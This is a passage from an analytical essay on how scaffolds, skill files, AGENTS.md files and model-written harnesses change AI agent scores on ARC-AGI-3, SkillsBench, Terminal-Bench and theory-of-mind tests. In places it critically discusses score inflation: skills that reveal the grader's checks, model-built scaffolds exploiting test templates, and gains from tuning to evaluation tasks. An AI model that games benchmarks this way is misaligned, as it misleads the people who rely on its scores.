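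### Games, strategies and general features

The organisers object to two ways of raising a score. The first is building in knowledge of particular games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves but would be useless on any other game. The second is building in strategies for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, through the prompt or the choice of tools. These strategies may well help on an unseen puzzle, but they won't help an agent with a different kind of task, such as handling refunds.

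General features, such as memory, help with almost any long task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts them even if each company uses its own, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to end up inside the models. It cites chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting a model to reason step by step and which OpenAI later built into o1.

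People disagree about whether some parts of a scaffold are strategies or general features. Symbolica built a scaffold in which one agent delegates exploring and testing to others. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the Hacker News user lairv relayed the builders' claim that the scaffold wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

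Even the Duke scaffold isn't purely general. Its prompt is only about 30 lines, but it includes a warning that most games limit the number of steps and a suggestion to look for connected shapes of one colour. When Fox and colleagues moved on to NetHack, a dungeon game with permanent death, they could keep the idea of a complete, searchable log but had to write new instructions, with advice on when to eat, how to behave in shops and which staircase ends the game.

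The log still helped in NetHack. Agents played five games in a row in the same dungeon, with or without a log of everything that had happened. With GPT-5.6, the best score of the five averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Both groups had the same advice about NetHack, so the advice can't explain the difference. The log made only a modest difference in the first game, when there was no earlier game to learn from.

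On the puzzle games, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% as a coding agent without the log and 41.2% with it. The log was of little use to an agent that could only read it, which scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and letting the agent write and edit files raised it to 41.2%.

Rodionov's earlier scaffold contained far more strategy. Its prompt of around 600 lines contained instructions for the model to write and update a simulator of each game. The scaffold scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, about four points more than Duke's, but used 5.8 times as many tokens (weighted by price). The lead could also be luck, since Rodionov's score comes from a single run and Duke's average has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

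Rodionov compared versions of the scaffold that added its parts one at a time, to see which ones mattered. Telling GPT-5.5 to maintain a simulator, rather than just a written description of the game, lowered its score by 3 to 8 points. The full package, which also told the model to simplify the simulator and check it against recorded moves, always scored highest, but once by less than a point. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the full package scored 98.8% and the written description 96.0%, but the full package used 3.4 times as many tokens. In the main experiment, the choice of model and reasoning effort usually affected the score more than any of these parts did. The average score across four versions of the scaffold rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 to 73% with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning effort.

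The most elaborate public scaffolds scored slightly higher. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Fox and colleagues calculate that the retained runs alone cost $6,447. The Duke scaffold reached 97.4% for $1,750 with Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Zeng and colleagues used. The extra point and a half therefore cost at least $4,700, which could be worth paying for a record but would be hard to justify for most work.

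More scaffolding didn't clearly help small models either. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winners of a competition on hidden games, who ran open models small enough to work offline. The first-place team, Tufa Labs, let its model write and run Python, much as Duke had, and found that handmade tools hurt performance. The third-place entry included a system for generating several possible moves and choosing between them, but its best run had that system switched off.

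### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch in March, Opus 4.6 had the best official score on the secret games, 0.5%. GPT-5.5 got 0.43% in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games to explain the low scores. The models often identified what a key did but not the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the second level, which required the real rule.

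By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of the low score to the test interface. OpenAI switched on two features that ChatGPT and Codex already used. One preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder compares this with the official 30.2% of Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is unreliable. The ARC Prize Foundation first described the public games as the easier ones, but now describes them as harder than the secret games it uses to test commercial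 models.

In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the same 55 secret games. With the standard interface, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second interface, called Provider Adapter, added OpenAI's two features. It contained no advice about the games and no tools for solving them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs, four of which are here:

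| Reasoning effort | Score with only its own notes | Score with reasoning preserved | Cost with only its own notes | Cost with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, preserving the reasoning added 36 points, but most of the year's progress came from better models, which had already raised the best score with a minimal interface from 0.5% to 62.7%.

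Better memory also made the runs cheaper. Part of the saving could have come from Astra wasting fewer moves on games it was going to lose. But even in the cases it solved with both interfaces, Astra used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again. In the break-even formula, preserving its reasoning raised *p*, the success rate, and lowered *r*, the cost of each run, whereas most additions to a scaffold raise both.

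Astra still cost far more than a person. The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while the foundation's human testers got about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. Hiring people to solve these puzzles would be much cheaper, even allowing for their failures and even if the scaffold were free.

### Solvers written during play

The foundation also ran Astra in the Duke scaffold, where it could write and run code. Astra created tools for each game, such as programs to read the board, predict the result of a move and search for a route. In tu93, the maze game, it started with maze_solver.py. When it met guards, it wrote combat_solver.py, and for guards that moved around, it wrote patrol_solver.py. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what had happened on the board.

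Weaker models had done some of this too. In a game where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 in the Duke scaffold wrote a simulator without being told to and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

Astra invented a shorthand for its notes even when it could not run code. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers right after the verbs refer to coloured mechanisms on the board. Anyone building a scaffold for that game would have had to work out the same mechanisms first.

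The model still had to do the game-specific work, but it now did so while playing, which moved the expense from *B*, the build cost, to *r*. Hard games can make *r* large. BP35 cost $298 in the Duke team's runs with Fable 5, more than four times the average for a game. Other builders have gone further and let the model revise the scaffold itself. Karten's *Continual Harness*, for example, has the model refine its own prompt.

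### What has to be paid for again

Knowledge of a game is valuable if somebody will play that game again. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games, and the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% using them. Somebody who expected to play those 25 games thousands of times could save a lot of money this way, but they would need a new manual for each of the 55 secret games.

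Suppose a searchable log takes 80 hours to build and a guide to one game takes 5. For a single game, the guide saves 75 hours and will probably help more. For 25 games, the guides take 125 hours and the log still takes 80. Another 55 games add 275 hours of writing guides and no extra work on the log, though each game still has to be played. Strategies for a whole kind of game fall between the two, because they can be reused for every puzzle of that kind, but NetHack needs new ones.

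The builder of an agent may not have to spend the 80 hours. OpenAI had already developed preserved reasoning and compaction for its other products, so the foundation only had to connect them to the games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes similar reuse by the developers of a general toolkit for building agents, who used the same minimal scaffold that their customers run in production.

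Two entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* from April fit this pattern. An agent that kept confirmed knowledge in a memory file scored 43.9% on the public games for $1,406. Another agent, which used nine skills extracted from competition records, scored 12.3% for $5,300. The agents differ in too many other ways to conclude that the memory file caused the gap, but the specialised skills evidently didn't guarantee a good result.

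R1's builders were right to put effort into encoding specific knowledge, because the same circuit boards appeared in thousands of orders. In ARC-AGI-3 every game has new rules, so a builder gains more from features that help the model discover the rules, and can let the model write the solver.

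## Choosing training data: how much written guidance an agent needs

Like players of ARC-AGI-3, researchers have to discover things, but they can start from published work. An expert who wants an agent to do research has to decide how much of that work to write into the scaffold. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several answers on the task of choosing training examples for a model, a routine job in AI development.

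### Ten thousand examples out of 665,298

The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures. Its usual training set has 665,298 conversations, most of them about an image, and the agent had to pick at most 10,000. It could read the data, write and run programs, and submit a selection. An automatic system then checked the selection for questions copied from the tests, trained the model on it, and returned the model's scores on eight tests of visual understanding. The agent couldn't change the training method or the tests. It had ten rounds, and its result was the best average score from any round.

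The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the full set. With 10,000 random examples, it averaged 31.9. With data chosen by three existing methods, ARDS, ICONS and LESS, it scored 33.2, 33.3 and 33.6.

Claude Code, running Opus 4.7 with only a description of the task, roughly matched the human-designed methods. Its average score of 33.7 was slightly higher than theirs, but it could keep the best of ten tries. Ten random selections averaged 31.9 and the best scored 32.5, so keeping the best of ten adds about 0.6 points by luck alone. With the same advantage, the human-designed methods would probably have reached 33.8 to 34.2. Matching them is still useful, because adapting such a method to new data takes a specialist's time.

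The agent reached that result mostly by adjusting the proportions of its data sources. In one session, it chose a balanced mix in the first round and spent most of the later rounds replacing a few hundred examples from one source with examples from another. Kang and colleagues had a model label every round, and by those labels the agent tried a new kind of method in only 27% of them.

### From an open instruction to a finished program

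Kang and colleagues propose that papers report how much guidance an agent had, on a ladder of five levels. The rule behind their best result shows what each level requires of an expert. It uses the model's loss on an example, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. The rule is to keep the examples with the highest loss, because they have the most to teach, but to leave out the most extreme ones, because their answers are probably garbled. An expert who wanted to pass this on might write:

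| Level | What the expert writes |
|---|---|
| Open instruction | "Choose up to 10,000 examples that raise the model's scores." |
| Broad prompt | The same, plus "Consider how difficult the examples are." |
| List of skills | The same, plus "There is a card on selecting by loss. Use it if it helps." |
| Executable skill card | "Run the model on each example and record the loss. Rank the examples and keep the highest. Check them for garbled answers." |
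| Scripted pipeline | A program that scores 50,000 examples, drops the 5% with the highest loss on the answer, and keeps the next 10,000 |

The expert can write the broad prompt in a minute with only a general idea, but to write the program, they have to know that high loss helps on these data and where to put the cutoff.

A vague hint can also mislead an agent. The study's list of strategies included a "balanced mix of easy/medium/hard" examples. When an agent chose examples of medium difficulty, it scored 32.0, slightly below random selection in that session. Choosing the hardest examples gave a score of 33.7.

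The ladder is a proposal for future papers, and it only partly matches the five conditions that Kang and colleagues tested. The open prompt corresponds to the lowest level, and a list of strategies, such as removing duplicates, counts as a broad prompt. In another condition, the agent could consult cards that each summarised one research paper, and these cards count as a list of skills.

The other two conditions were prescriptive scaffolds, which set steps the agent had to follow. One required it to begin every round by writing an observation, a hypothesis, the expected effect and a minimal change, and to cite concrete evidence. This scaffold doesn't fit on the ladder because it contains almost no knowledge of data selection. The other required the agent to choose a published method from the cards in every round, explain why it applied, and adapt it into working code. It is closest to an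 executable skill card, although the cards only outlined a procedure and referred to the paper for details. No condition gave the agent a scripted pipeline, but ICONS and ARDS show roughly what a fixed method achieves without an agent.

### What the rules changed

These are the results for Claude Code with Opus 4.7:

| Guidance | Mean score | Best score | Rounds that tried a new kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
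| Open prompt | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional paper cards | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Evidence required | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Adapting a paper required | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

Optional guidance affected the agent's plans more than its data selections. The agent would name an ambitious method, then go back to changing proportions or filtering by length, which took less effort and often gave a small gain.

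Requiring evidence made the results worse, and one session suggests why. The agent proposed moving 200 examples from book covers to photographs, cited several earlier runs, and predicted a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points. The score rose by 0.2. But earlier in the session, changing only the random seed for a selection had lowered the score by 0.8, so the agent's careful reasoning was mostly an explanation of noise. Requiring the change to be minimal may have made this worse, because the effects of small changes are the hardest to tell apart from luck.

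The agent made larger changes when it had to adapt a paper. In the best session, it tried five published approaches, including removing near-duplicates and having a model grade the quality of each example, and all five scored below random selection. The sixth, selecting by loss, scored 33.7. The agent saw that the model had become worse at describing images and reading text, and suspected that some of the hardest examples were corrupt. Using an idea from a paper on image captions, it screened for answer quality by dropping the 5% of examples with the highest loss on the answer, which raised the score to 34.9. ICONS needed 100,000 examples to reach 34.5.

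This is good work, but the 34.9 score comes from one training run, on a task where a new seed can lower the score by 0.8 points. The average gain over the open prompt was only 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored 34.2 with the open prompt, which is higher than Opus 4.7's average with the strictest rules. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Kang and colleagues describe three sessions per agent and report an average of 33.7 for the open prompt, but three sessions with scores ranging from 32.5 to 34.0 can average at most 33.5.

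The pattern reappeared with another agent, Codex, which scored 33.5 with the open prompt, 33.0 when it had to cite evidence and 34.3 when it had to adapt papers. Requiring the agent to adapt papers therefore probably helps, though by less than the headline result suggests. More computing time can replace some of the guidance, since the open-prompt agent's average was still improving when Kang and colleagues extended the sessions to 50 rounds.

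### Who did the research?

Kang and colleagues argue that heavy guidance can raise an agent's performance while reducing its autonomy. An open task tests whether the agent can discover a method, while a heavily guided task tests whether it can carry out and adapt someone else's method. Both are worth knowing, but scores from the two kinds of task aren't comparable.

The distinction is a good one, but the amount of detail in the guidance is a poor measure of how much research the expert has done. In this task, the research was finding out which method works on these data, which only training runs could show. The cards described methods that had worked elsewhere. The agent still had to try five that failed, pick a sixth, and work out what was wrong with it. The abstract describes the agent as composing the winning method "without human design input", which is fair as a description of the combination,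 but both components came from published papers.

If the expert had supplied only the card on selecting by loss, the agent would have avoided the five failures. But the expert would have needed to know that this was the right card, either from long experience or by running the same trials. An expert who recommends a single card has in effect done most of the research, whereas a library of cards leaves the agent to find the method that works. A scripted pipeline leaves nothing to discover, and a company could run it without an agent.

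For one dataset, writing the pipeline therefore takes at least as much work as doing the research. The pipeline is worth writing only if the same rule works on other data, which is far from certain. D4, a method for removing redundant text from much larger training sets, scored 32.0 here, about the same as choosing at random.

An expert can help without knowing the answer, however. The two strict conditions banned a list of shallow tricks, and ruling out a bad habit is much easier than naming the right method. The cards also took little work to make, because Claude Code compiled them from the papers with a template. Most of the work was the research in those papers, which had already been done.

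### Skill files that supply a missing method

The cards are skills, the kind of instruction package that *EvoClawBench* tested. Many agents can now use skills, and some skills also contain programs or reference material. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), an agent at first sees only a short description of each skill, and it reads a skill's instructions when the description seems to fit the task.

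*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help. It used 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each with a program that checks the answer. It ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold three times on every task, with and without expert-written skills. Each skill had to apply to a whole class of problems and could not contain answers to the task being tested.

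The expert-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. In one task, the agent had to use flow records to identify rivers at risk of flooding. US government hydrologists use the Log-Pearson Type III distribution for this. Without the skill, agents improvised simpler statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. When the skill gave them the name of the distribution and the function calls for fitting it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

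A gain like that can quickly make up for the time spent writing the skill. Suppose a skill takes eight hours to write and test, and a specialist would need two and a half hours for each task. If running and checking the agent take the same effort as before, the average gain of 16.6 points saves about 25 minutes per task, so the skill makes up for those eight hours after 20 tasks. With a gain as large as the one on the flood task, it does so after five.

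Most skills will help less than this. Li and colleagues chose skills from the best quarter of those available, and their reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The ten tasks with the largest gains account for nearly half of the total improvement. Some skills also contained the exact file format or property that the grading program checked for. That is legitimate expertise if a customer would require the same format, but otherwise it is closer to telling the agent how it will be graded.

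Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session wrote the files without solving the task, and a fresh session then used them:

| Agent | No skills | Model-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with the model-written skills than with none, and bad advice only partly explains this. In most of the Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill files. In one Claude Code run, the writing session produced a correct 3D model but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run then ended before the second session produced anything.

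Some of the advice was also bad. One skill contained a confident warning that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agents that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even this example is doubtful, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

The paper cards in the data study were also model-written, and they seem to have helped. This is probably because Claude Code was condensing published research, whereas the agents in SkillsBench had only the task and what they already knew, so they couldn't write down facts they were missing.

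It isn't clear whether better models need skills less. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports gains of 5.5 to 22 points from skills, with smaller models generally gaining more than larger ones from the same developer. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 was the strongest model without skills and still gained 16 to 20 points, while the weakest model gained only 4. But the hydrologists' method is public knowledge, so a later model may well apply it without help.

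### Files that repeat what the agent can find

Programmers write similar guidance for software projects, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of every task. The file usually gives an overview of the project, the commands for building and testing it, and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written guidance files for agents, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which had no such files. Each agent worked both without a file and with one generated by a model. On the new tasks, it also worked with the developers' file.

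The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The generated files raised the cost of runs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But the overviews didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner, probably because an agent can list a project's folders itself.

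Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at failures that came close to passing. In one, the task was to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The agent wasn't missing any fact about the project, so a better description of it wouldn't have helped. Across Khatri's 288 runs, context files had no measurable effect on success, although the runs covered only 17 tasks and could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

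The main objection to writing a guidance file is that nobody knows whether the 2.4-point gain is real, though a gain of even a few points would be worth having. In the larger study, the developers' files added at most 16 cents to the cost of running each task. Suppose the gain is real, a file costs $100 to write, and a failed task costs $100 to redo. The file then saves about $2.24 per task and breaks even after 45 tasks, which a busy project completes quickly. The tests also check only whether the code works, so they would not measure any benefit from a file that makes an agent follow the team's conventions.

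Both studies suggest leaving out whatever the agent can find on its own. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that aren't already in the project's other documents. One project in Khatri's study had a useful warning of this kind, that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, but one sentence could plausibly save that much time.

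### When more guidance makes things worse

In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills. The drops were small, with the worst equivalent to 4 runs out of 54, and may be partly due to chance. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill had typically prescribed a method that was correct but too heavy for the problem, or had replaced a simpler approach that the agent would otherwise have used. They recommend that skill authors state when a method doesn't apply and give a simpler alternative.

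Adding more skill files didn't add more benefit. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10. Tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points, though there were just five of them. Each group contained different tasks, so their difficulty might explain some of the gap.

*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tests more cleanly what happens when guidance accumulates. It gave seven models pairs of skill files for the same job, written so that a program could check every rule. The models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was alone, but 61% to 62% when a second skill was present. In most cases, the model followed one file and ignored rules that appeared only in the other, even where the two were compatible. Telling the model which skill had priority didn't restore the dropped rules, but merging the two files into one did. The models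 then followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be met together.

When skill files clash, somebody has to notice and merge them, so each new skill can add to the upkeep of the old ones. This work often doesn't happen. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, compared real skill files with published advice on writing them and found at least one fault in more than 99% of the files. Later revisions rarely removed these faults.

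## When a model writes the scaffold

Agents in SkillsBench did worse with skills that a model had written than with no skills, but the model had to write them without trying the tasks. A model that can run its scaffold, look at the mistakes and try again does much better. The build cost, *B*, is then mostly computing time, and the scaffold might save that much after far fewer tasks than one that took experts months to build.

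### Strong models build for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker model, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model had to answer 3,900 questions from four published tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want.

Each builder started with a folder that held instructions, a file showing how to call the weaker model, and 195 of the questions with their answers. It worked inside an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on the 195 examples, examined the wrong answers and revised the scaffold, repeating the process as many times as it chose. Then it handed over a script, which a person ran on the full test.

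The median builder, instructed to be sparing, ran the examples five times. More runs probably wouldn't have helped much, because the number of runs had almost no relation to the final score.

Of the 72 builds, 57 were for GPT-5.4-mini and 15 were for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini beat the plain model, with an average score of 76.3%. GPT-5.5 wrote the best one, which raised the score by about 42 points. It came close to UserHarness, a scaffold for such questions that two of the same researchers had helped to design by hand:

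| Test | What it asks about | GPT-5.4-mini alone | Best model-written scaffold | UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Whether someone saw a change | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 57% | 84% | 87% |
| MMToM-QA | Goals behind a person's actions at home | 41% | 89% | 98% |
| MuMA-ToM | Goals and beliefs of several people | 47% | 92% | 96% |
| Average | | 48.8% | 91.2% | 93.9% |

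The full test seems to include the 195 examples, but that hardly matters. Even if the best scaffold got all of them right, it still scored about 90.7% on the rest.

Results varied a lot between builders and between builds by the same builder. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71.1% at its lowest reasoning effort and 85.6% at its highest. Three builds by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ranged from 66.9% to 87.0%. Qian and colleagues suggest building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one that scores best on the examples. This is sensible because scores on the examples predicted the final scores very well. However, *B* then has to include the discarded builds.

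A better model would often have done as well as a scaffold. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1% by itself, about the same as the average for GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold. Scaffolds raised Gemini's average to 87.1%, a smaller gain than GPT-5.4-mini's. Every builder's scaffold lowered Gemini's score on at least one of the four tests, and one lowered its overall score to 68.5%.

### Answers from ordinary code

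Nearly all the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini forced the answer into the right format, switched off random variation in the model's output, and identified which of the four tests a question came from. Only three used voting over several answers, and only seven added a second check.

The best scaffolds answered most of the questions without calling the model. Suppose that in a BigToM story, Ana fills a jug with milk and someone then swaps the milk for juice. If the story says that Ana didn't see the swap, she still believes the jug holds milk. A short program can look for the sentence about what Ana saw and pick the matching answer. Hi-ToM takes more work, but a program can record who was in the room each time an object moved, and look up where each person last saw it. On average, code answered about 94% of BigToM questions, half of those in Hi-ToM and just over a third of those in MuMA-ToM, where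 the program has to interpret free conversation.

In the best scaffold, code answered 86% of the questions, which left about 550 for GPT-5.4-mini. One of Opus 4.7's scaffolds, which scored 87.9%, answered almost every question with code, so Opus had in effect written an expert system. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, so *r* in the break-even formula falls nearly to the cost of checking.

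Across the 18 builds with a record of how they reached each answer, the share of questions answered by code correlated with the score at 0.72. Qian and colleagues treat the use of code as the main reason for the gains. It probably explains part of them, but strong builders also wrote more code and may have done better for other reasons. Among GPT-5.5's five builds, the two that used code for 98% and 99% of questions scored slightly below the one that used it for 86%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% with code answering less than half of the questions.

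### Expertise or exam technique?

Published tests often follow templates, which a builder with 195 solved examples can find. Qian and colleagues don't consider using these templates cheating, because they see finding them as part of a builder's ability. The instructions forbade hard-coding the answers, and scores on the full test were only about two points lower than on the examples, so the builders hadn't just memorised the examples.

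However, the plain model's scores suggest that some of the gain came from removing a handicap. BigToM offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored only 49% there, although it scored 98% on MuMA-ToM. A model that strong is unlikely to be confused about who saw what. It is more likely that the plain prompt or the layout of the questions misled it. GPT-5.4-mini scored 41% on MMToM-QA, which is worse than guessing between two answers and suggests that it systematically misread the questions. Some questions ask for the least likely explanation instead of the most likely one, and scaffolds with code to handle this averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.3% for those without it.

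*SIA*, a paper on self-improving AI, reports that when models edit scaffolds, they mostly improve routine software, such as code for reading the output correctly and retrying after errors, and rarely add reasoning about the subject. The better scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' study did add such reasoning. They used knowledge of the task to track who knows what through a story, much as a person would. The eight strongest scaffolds got 99.9% of the simplest Hi-ToM questions right but 70.0% of the hardest, which involve beliefs nested four deep.

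Whether template-based code is useful depends on where the next questions come from. R1's next order always used the same catalogue, but nobody regularly needs BigToM questions answered. The study tested all its scaffolds on the four tests that had supplied the examples, so it doesn't show how well they would work on a real conversation.

### A coding scaffold that starts with one tool

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar loop to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The starting scaffold's only tool was the command line. One GPT-5.4 agent attempted the tasks, a second read the records and diagnosed the failures, and a third edited the scaffold. For each edit, the third agent had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. The system compared these predictions with the next round's results and undid edits that hadn't worked.

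After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, which people had built by hand, scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues then added each part of the finished scaffold to the starting one separately:

| Added to the starting scaffold | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
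| Prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory held only 12 lessons about awkward cases, yet it accounted for most of the gain and did better on hard tasks than the full scaffold. The tool was a 1,364-line program that pointed out relevant information in nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the model's steps, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The prompt's 79 lines of general working rules may have done harm, though a drop of 2.3 points is only about two tasks. The memory, middleware and prompt all pushed the agent to recheck its work, so together they wasted time on long tasks.

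The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks that improved from one round to the next. It predicted only 11% of those that got worse, so a person who relied on its explanations would have missed most of these declines.

The 77.0% is also the best score among ten versions, measured on the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits, so part of the gain could be luck or tuning to those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the edits, the success rate was 75.6% with the new scaffold and 75.2% with the starting one, a difference of two problems out of 500, although the new scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. On the original 89 tasks, it also raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5 to 10 points.

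The number of tasks needed to break even depends almost entirely on which of these gains a user would get. Ten rounds with at least two attempts at each task make at least 1,780 attempts. If an attempt costs $1 and a failed task costs $100 to redo, a gain of 7.3 points would cover the cost of 1,780 attempts after about 244 tasks. With a gain of 0.4 points and 12% cheaper runs, it would take about 3,400 tasks. If a new model made the scaffold obsolete after twelve weeks, its owner would need to run about 40 tasks a day to break even with the smaller gain.

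### The same method with separate test tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, reran this method on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. They used 45 tasks to guide the edits, 10 to choose the best version and 34 unseen tasks to test it. Test scores for the three models changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points, an average of about zero.

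This is only a partial replication, because Wang and colleagues used five rounds instead of ten, made one attempt per task, and left out an agent that collected ideas from public sources. A test on 34 tasks could also miss a gain of a few points. But together with the result on SWE-bench Verified, the test suggests that most of the 7.3 points wouldn't carry over to new work.

A simpler use of the same computing did better. Letting the model attempt each task five times and choose among its answers raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the rewritten scaffold got 67.4%. Five attempts raise the running cost of every later task, whereas a scaffold is built only once, so a scaffold that generalised well could still be the better choice for someone with thousands of tasks.

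Model-written scaffolds can also take more tokens to run. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a model that could rewrite a 142-line scaffold without restrictions produced one that used 451,600 tokens per task, nearly four times as many as the original. When the researchers moved the scaffolds to another model, the freely rewritten one solved 30.0% of the tasks, while one whose edits had to pass a part-by-part check solved 37.5% with less than a quarter of the tokens.

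### Revising the scaffold during play

Karten's Continual Harness builds its scaffold while it plays a game. It starts without tools or advice for the game, and the model can change its own prompt, its notes, a set of small programs called skills, and the helper agents it calls on. At intervals, and whenever a level or a game ends, the model rereads the record of play in a separate call and corrects all four. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the harness reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a scaffold people had built for those games.

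On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, Karten compared Continual Harness with Hermes, a general scaffold that can also save skills. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Continual Harness scored 20.5% for $774, and Hermes scored 8.3% for $5,674. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's moves. The model in Hermes wrote similar programs but almost never saved them, so it had to write them again.

Some of the cost difference comes from a rule that people set. Continual Harness stopped playing a level after five times as many moves as a person needs, while Hermes could make 10,000 moves. Under ARC-AGI-3's scoring, a level that takes more than five times the human number of moves earns less than 4%, so stopping there saves a lot of money and loses hardly any score. Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64, but used far more moves on them.

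Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on the same games, because they gave both methods the same number of moves. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a good fixed scaffold. Letting the model revise its notes during play raised the score to 59.3%, and letting it also write skills and tools raised it to 77.5%. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, went from 21.1% to 38.2%. Opus 4.8 also improved on five long strategy and adventure games, but by less, from 48.3% to 54.7%.

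The method that failed on Terminal-Bench probably works here because the games are unfamiliar, leave much more room for improvement, and give constant feedback. A long game also repeats the same small jobs many times. A program that finds a route on level two can be useful on every later level. A tool can therefore save as much work as it took to build within a single game, even if nobody plays that game again.

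### Is this the ability that was missing?

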